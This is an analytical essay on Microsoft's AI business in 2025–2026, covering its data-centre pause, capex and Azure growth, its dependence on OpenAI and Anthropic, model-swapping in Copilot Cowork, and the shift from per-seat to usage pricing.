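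### Did Microsoft build too little?

Thompson called the January results the strongest example yet of the cost of having too few chips, and worried that TSMC was expanding too cautiously. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres and chips, had already put much of the blame on Microsoft.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, describe a "Big Pause". From early 2023 to mid-2024, Microsoft signed leases for more future data-centre capacity than all the other hyperscalers combined. It then froze new leasing, dropped preliminary agreements for several gigawatts of capacity from Phoenix to the Nordic countries, and slowed its own construction. SemiAnalysis counts more than 3.5 gigawatts of paused capacity that Microsoft would otherwise have built by 2028. Microsoft added nearly one gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace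 the paused capacity would take most of a year to add.

Press reports of the slowdown appeared in early 2025, but SemiAnalysis dates the halt in leasing to soon after Scott told Thompson that he would spend more if he could.

Oracle, Meta, Google and others took the sites Microsoft gave up, and Oracle took much of OpenAI's business, including the first Stargate contract. SemiAnalysis estimates that Oracle signed more than $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI in a year, worth about $150 billion in gross profit. Spread over five years, that profit is $30 billion a year, which according to the article would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by more than 18%, though the correct figure is about 15%. The estimate comes from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells, and it assumes OpenAI can pay Oracle for years to come.

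Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that Microsoft gave up some of this business deliberately. If it had won all of OpenAI's contracts, OpenAI would have provided close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at a lower return than Azure usually earned. But they also blame slow construction. More than two years after work began, Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre for OpenAI was still not running, while Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, opened in about 16 months. Microsoft then had to cover its shortage by renting GPUs from neoclouds and reselling them at a thinner margin.

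Nadella had been defending his restraint since the previous autumn. In October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he told analysts that Microsoft did not want a business in which all the demand came for "just one meter", and that he felt better the day after each refusal. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he gave a technical reason, which was that new generations of chips can need very different power and cooling, so a company that builds everything at once gets "stuck with" what it built.

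In June 2026, Thompson asked Nadella whether Microsoft had underinvested. Microsoft was putting a smaller share of its free cash flow into capex than its peers, which Thompson said would have been a compliment four months earlier. "Not really," Nadella answered. He said a hyperscaler needs a few big customers and a "massive long tail" of smaller ones, and he had not wanted to give all of Microsoft's computing power to one AI company. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres eventually. Once he had decided against serving only one customer, it made no sense to "build 10 gigawatts in Texas", because Microsoft's other customers are all over the world.

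This explains why Microsoft let Oracle have Abilene, but not why Microsoft ran short of capacity for the other customers Nadella says he was trying to serve. SemiAnalysis also disputes how much location matters. When a model takes several minutes to answer, a few thousandths of a second of extra delay from a more distant data centre doesn't matter, so a large site in Texas could have served many customers besides OpenAI. It would have been less useful to companies that must keep their data in a particular country, and Nadella is counting on having many such customers.

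Hood has since made the pause harder to defend. On the July call (Microsoft, 2026), an analyst asked how the company would protect itself if the industry built too much. She replied that chips are the largest cost and that Microsoft can stop ordering them fairly quickly, while land and buildings are a smaller part of the total. By that reasoning, Microsoft could have kept building through 2024 and 2025 and held back on chips if demand disappointed. Instead, it slowed down on land and buildings, which are cheaper and take longer to replace. Microsoft seems to have built too little, even if Nadella was right to turn down some of OpenAI's largest orders.

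### Spending and dependence in late 2026

Azure's growth and Microsoft's spending have both accelerated since January. The latest figures come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* and Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026).

| | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capex** | $37.5 billion | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |
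| **Azure revenue growth** | 39% | 43% | 48% |
| **Commercial RPO** | $625 billion | $678 billion | $677 billion |
| **OpenAI's share of RPO** | About 45% | At least 32% (estimate) | Not in the headline results |

The latest capex figure understates the increase. In July Microsoft lengthened the period over which it expects to use its buildings, an accounting change that moves many new data-centre leases out of capex. Even with that change, Hood had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter. She said spending fell short because some outside suppliers delivered capacity late. She now expects capex of about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

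Azure's revenue in the quarter was $33.17 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) says that Azure's growth could reach 50% in the current quarter. Hood told analysts that engineers had freed up capacity by getting more work out of existing chips and storage, but demand still exceeded supply. She also said that Microsoft had sold model access at higher prices than it expected.

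Azure's growth passed 40% within two quarters of the January sell-off. That helps Thompson's case, since giving priority to Microsoft's own products did no lasting damage to Azure's growth. But Azure and those products are less separate than the argument over allocation implied. Hood said in July that heavier use of GitHub Copilot, one of Microsoft's own products, had contributed to Azure's growth.

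OpenAI's share of contracted revenue has probably fallen. In July, Microsoft reported that commercial RPO had grown 84% in a year, which implies an earlier total of about $368 billion. Excluding OpenAI, it had grown 25%. Other customers could therefore account for at most about $461 billion of the new total, assuming none of the earlier total came from OpenAI. That leaves at least $217 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. The January figures imply that OpenAI had roughly $29 billion of contracts at the end of 2024. If it had about the same amount in mid-2025, its share in July was closer to 37%.

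OpenAI's share of Microsoft's actual revenue is rising as Microsoft delivers on those contracts. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its cut of OpenAI's sales, and was still owed $6 billion, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue, compared with the 11% that Bishop reported for the following quarter. OpenAI accounts for much more of Microsoft's AI revenue, about 70% according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings cited in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

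Microsoft's next big AI customer, Anthropic, is a similar kind of company to OpenAI. It has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, as Herrera reports from its stock market prospectus. The deal makes Microsoft less reliant on OpenAI, but it commits more of Azure's capacity to an AI lab that Nadella expects to build its own data centres.

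## Can Microsoft swap the models inside its products?

Anthropic also supplies models for Microsoft's own software, in competition with OpenAI. If the two companies' models are interchangeable, Microsoft can pick the cheaper one for each task and keep the profit that comes from controlling the customer relationship. Thompson worries that a model may work best with a harness built for it. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks. If the company that trains the model also makes the best harness, Microsoft has to buy both from that company, which can then charge more.

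### The case Microsoft made in 2024

In May 2024, Nadella told Stratechery that business customers were most excited about "models-as-a-service", a choice of models they could rent as needed. He said Copilot would mix OpenAI's GPT-4o with other models, including Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. In the long run, he believed more in "horizontal specialization", with different companies competing at each layer, than in one company making every layer.

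Scott described the layers of what Microsoft calls the Copilot stack. The bottom layer is a large model. The layers above it are the customer's data and a retrieval system that finds what the model needs for a task. Orchestration software then divides the work among several models based on cost, quality or privacy, and sends some of it to small models on the user's PC. Microsoft could own most of this stack without owning the large model.

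Thompson asked Scott whether Office could run on any model "if push comes to shove". Scott avoided saying yes. He said the issue was "less about commoditization" than about having access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, while others worked out how to make each generation cheaper. He added that Phi did not replace anything. Thompson's article that month went further than Scott was willing to, arguing that the OpenAI board crisis had pushed Microsoft to make models replaceable.

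### Bing, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Bing was the first test of what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology. In February 2023, users found that long conversations with its new chatbot could bring out an argumentative, emotional persona called Sydney. Microsoft soon limited their length. Three years later, Thompson wrote in Stratechery that Sydney "remains the single most compelling AI experience I've had", and that one could argue that suppressing Sydney also suppressed Bing's growth prospects. Nobody can test that claim, and a search engine that argues with users has obvious drawbacks. But Microsoft changed the product drastically by changing the rules around the model, which supports its view that the surrounding software matters.

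GitHub Copilot is harder for Microsoft to explain. It was early to market with a model that completed programmers' code, and Thompson told Nadella in June 2026 that everyone had assumed Microsoft had won. Nadella said GitHub had gone on to add chat and tasks before "Anthropic showed up with a model" and a different approach. He said the important change was the "agent loop", in which a model works on a task in repeated steps. Thompson suggested that Cursor, a rival code editor, had taken Microsoft's customers even before Anthropic did. Nadella disagreed and compared Cursor to Borland, a maker of programming tools that Microsoft outlasted in the PC era.

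GitHub Copilot is good evidence for Thompson's view, because the agent loop joins a model to a harness. Copilot lets developers choose among models, including Anthropic's, but it still lost its lead. Thompson had also heard that switching models in Copilot was "not quite as easy as you might think".

Having several models available did help when a supplier had to withdraw one. GitHub added Claude Fable 5 to Copilot on 9 June and suspended it three days later, following an announcement by Anthropic (GitHub, 2026). Developers lost the most capable option, but Copilot kept working, and they could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other Claude models.

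Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and the other office programs, had 15 million paying users in January 2026. Thompson called this "a tiny fraction" of Microsoft 365's customers. *Microsoft 365 Gets Copilot Cowork and Claude* cites 450 million commercial users, which makes the share about 3.3%. Nadella emphasized usage instead, telling investors that the average number of conversations per user had doubled in a year. Thompson was unsure how well any of Microsoft's Copilots worked. By that January, Anthropic had also released a product aimed at the same office workers.

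### Copilot Cowork and the harness argument

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that takes over a user's computer to work across several applications. Within days, Microsoft product leaders told colleagues that it looked like a competitor to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Holmes in *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic*.

Microsoft responded in March with Copilot Cowork, which it built with Anthropic. A user might ask it to prepare for a customer meeting, and it would assemble the presentation, gather the financial figures, email the team and schedule preparation time. Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, told Fortune (2026) that Copilot Cowork used Anthropic's Claude model and the same "agentic harness" as Anthropic's product. Microsoft's main addition was to run the agent in the cloud, under the security rules and permissions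 a company already applies to its Microsoft 365 data.

Microsoft also announced E7, a top-level Microsoft 365 bundle priced at $99 per user per month. It includes Copilot, security software and Agent 365, a product for managing agents. Thompson regarded Cowork as the main reason to buy the bundle. According to the public summary of his paid Update, Microsoft is trying to commoditise its complements, while Anthropic has "a point of integration of their own" that is "good enough" for Microsoft to build a bundle on.

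He expanded on this in Thompson and Sharp's free weekly digest. Microsoft had come to bet, he wrote, that the infrastructure around models would matter more than the models, but Copilot Cowork suggested to him that the companies that make a model are best able to harness its abilities. Parekh used "harness" for almost the opposite relationship, treating Microsoft's Copilot as the harness through which Claude Cowork reaches business customers. Both descriptions fit the March product, in which Anthropic's software directed the model's work and Microsoft controlled access to the customer and the data.

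### Which models does Cowork use?

When Thompson put his argument to Nadella in June, he suggested that Cowork had to be "the whole package" and that its model might not be easy to replace. Nadella said the model was easy to replace. He said the version he was using was "already mostly defaulted GPT" and ran on the harness that Microsoft had built for GitHub Copilot. Thompson conceded the point during the interview. Before publishing the interview, he checked Microsoft's documentation, which still listed only Anthropic's models, and added two notes saying so.

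The documentation was right about what most customers could buy. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) listed Anthropic models for general use and GPT-5.5 only for customers in Frontier. This is Microsoft's early-access programme, unrelated to OpenAI's platform of the same name. Nadella was presumably describing an internal version.

Nadella was soon right about the product too. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's running record of Cowork releases, lists the changes, and *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) covers those from September.

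| 2026 | Models available in Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|
| **30 March** | Claude only, for early-access customers |
| **16 June** | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 for all customers; GPT-5.5 in early access |
| **9 July** | GPT-5.6 added as the preferred model |
| **22 September** | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol added |

Cowork now uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Users can choose one or leave the decision to an automatic setting. In June, Microsoft said this setting would pick Anthropic for visual work such as presentations and OpenAI for research with citations. Microsoft has also kept adding models to Copilot as a whole. The latest addition it lists is Claude Fable 5.2, on 11 November.

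Within four months of launch, Microsoft had replaced Anthropic's models as the preferred choice in a product that Anthropic helped to build. If Nadella's account is correct, it had replaced the harness too. Thompson's doubt that the parts could be swapped now looks mistaken. But his claim about who makes the best use of models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had a successful agent first in both coding and office work, and Microsoft followed.

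### What swapping involves

A model can be replaceable and still work better in some harnesses than in others. Nadella said that Microsoft trains its own MAI models in its own harness by default, which suggests that the pairing matters. Microsoft and OpenAI also worked together to optimise GPT-5.6 for Microsoft 365, according to Microsoft's release record.

Microsoft's best evidence for its own harness is a cost comparison from June. It ran Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork with the same model, Opus 4.8, and reported that its own product cost 30–40% less per prompt. Using the same model helps isolate the effect of the surrounding software. But Microsoft's staff ran the test themselves, with only 12 prompts and 125 runs, and published results for cost but not quality. The tasks also used work data, which Claude Cowork had to reach through a connector to Microsoft 365, so Microsoft may have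 been measuring the advantage of already holding the customer's files.

Using a second supplier has drawbacks. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, pointed out that using Claude sent data from Azure to servers in Amazon's or Google's cloud, mostly in the United States, whereas OpenAI's models ran on Azure. It also expected Microsoft's operating expenses to rise. Microsoft has since addressed part of the data problem. In November it announced that it was bringing Claude in Copilot into its EU Data Boundary, the arrangement for keeping European customers' data in Europe.

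Microsoft also has a financial reason to prefer GPT, since its licence lets it run OpenAI's models on its own chips. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Microsoft will not only run the model directly but also use it through OpenAI's API, as an ordinary customer would, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

Having several suppliers lets Microsoft combine their models as well as replace one with another, which a company that sells only its own models would find awkward to copy. Microsoft first added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2025, as an option in Researcher, an agent that prepares reports (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes a later version of Researcher in which Claude reviews GPT's answers before the user sees them, and another feature that shows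 different models' answers side by side.

### Fewer seats, more usage

Even with interchangeable models, Microsoft has a pricing problem because it sells office software mainly through per-seat licences, which charge for each human user. In February 2026, Thompson traced this pricing to Active Directory, the system companies use to manage employees' accounts and permissions, which tied Microsoft's business products together. Microsoft was now building agents on the same foundation with Work IQ, a layer that lets AI draw on a company's people, documents and communications. Thompson thought this was the right place for Microsoft to start, but the "one big problem" was that this foundation was shrinking. Microsoft sells fewer seats if agents let a company employ fewer people.

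In June, Thompson asked Nadella whether E7 was an attempt to earn more from each user as the number of users fell. Nadella favored charging for both seats and usage. He described a seat as a bundle of "usage entitlements" that lets a company's finance department plan its spending, with consumption charges for anything beyond it. He was less keen on charging for results, because customers who get a good outcome don't necessarily want to share it.

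He changed his mind about the economics because of agents. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, so Microsoft could once expect better hardware to offset the cost of new features, and he said it had gone more than a decade without raising Microsoft 365 prices. A thousand agents working around the clock would cost far more to serve. He compared the change to the move from selling server software to selling cloud subscriptions. He had feared that subscriptions would merely replace existing sales, but they brought in customers who had never bought a server.

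Copilot Cowork already works this way. Each user needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which has a standard price of $30 a month (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*). The customer also pays for each task in credits, which cost one cent each. The number of credits depends on the model, the data retrieved, the tools used and the running time. GitHub Copilot switched to charging by usage on 1 June.

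Foley also reports that Microsoft now charges when a customer's own agents, or another company's, access Microsoft 365 data through the Work IQ API. This is Microsoft's most direct protection against a fall in the number of paid seats, because it can earn money from an agent that someone else built and that runs on someone else's model.

### How many seats could Microsoft afford to lose?

The following example is illustrative. It uses prices of $60 a user a month for E5, the bundle below E7, and $99 for E7, and it ignores discounts. A company with 1,000 employees on E5 pays Microsoft $60,000 a month. If it moves everyone who remains to E7, the share of seats it can cut before Microsoft's revenue falls is:

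1 − (old price ÷ new price) = 1 − (60 ÷ 99) = 39.4%

The company could cut 393 seats, and the remaining 607 would bring Microsoft $60,093. E7 therefore protects Microsoft well against seat cuts when a customer upgrades from E5 alone.

It gives much less when the customer already has Copilot. E5 plus a $30 Copilot licence costs $90 a user, or $90,000 for the whole company. Microsoft's revenue would then fall if the customer cut more than about 9% of its seats, or 90 seats. The customers most likely to replace staff with agents are probably those that already use Copilot heavily, so the 9% figure may be more relevant.

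Usage charges could make up the difference. If the first company halved its workforce to 500 and moved those employees to E7, Microsoft would receive $49,500 a month from seats, $10,500 less than before. Replacing that would take 1.05 million credits, or $21 of usage for each remaining employee. But Microsoft would spend some of that money on computing power and might pay some to Anthropic or OpenAI, so it could keep its revenue and still lose profit.

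Customers also have to predict the bill. Microsoft leaves Cowork off by default and lets administrators set spending limits for the company, groups and individual users. Shelton (2026, *Meter Made*), who advises companies on Microsoft licences, suggested in March that the winners in AI may be those that "control the operating environment in which those models run", and that E7 was Microsoft's bet on doing so. After Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, he felt vindicated, but he also noted that these costs are hard to budget for.

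### Chinese models and the future of Office

Usage pricing gives both Microsoft and its customers a reason to use cheaper models. "Once you have consumption, everyone will optimize," Nadella told Thompson. He described a demonstration for Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, in which a model with 5 billion parameters delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion.

Some of the cheapest capable models are Chinese, and anyone can download their weights. Microsoft began offering several of them to Azure developers in March 2026 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros 'Cowork' Feature for Copilot, AI Updates* (2026) lists four models at launch, three from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and one open model from OpenAI. Nadella said customers could take an open model from Fireworks, tune it and use it in Copilot.

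Microsoft considered going further and putting a Chinese model in Cowork itself. In June, it told Axios that it was exploring a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (*Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork*, 2026). The same day, it announced a low-cost model called Cowork 1 and promised to release it within weeks, but didn't name the model it was based on. In late September, rquickenden was still describing Microsoft's own models as "coming soon" to Copilot.

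Thompson returned to the subject in a paid Update, and its public summary on Stratechery's *Copilot* page calls Microsoft "very incentivized to use Chinese models". The incentive is that a good open model would limit what Anthropic and OpenAI could charge Microsoft. Axios noted that using a Chinese model could attract criticism, which is a greater risk for a company that relies on the trust of cautious businesses.

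The summaries of two later Updates concern the software people see. In one, Thompson praises Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, for no longer relying on its user interface to keep customers, because the interface is "disappearing for everyone". The other, with "Office Convergence" in its title, describes Microsoft and Anthropic as releasing "dueling operating system updates".

Microsoft has been moving its office programs into Copilot, where people have been able to create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files since October. If they start doing this in Anthropic's software instead, Microsoft could still charge for access to the files through Work IQ, but it would no longer choose which model is used.
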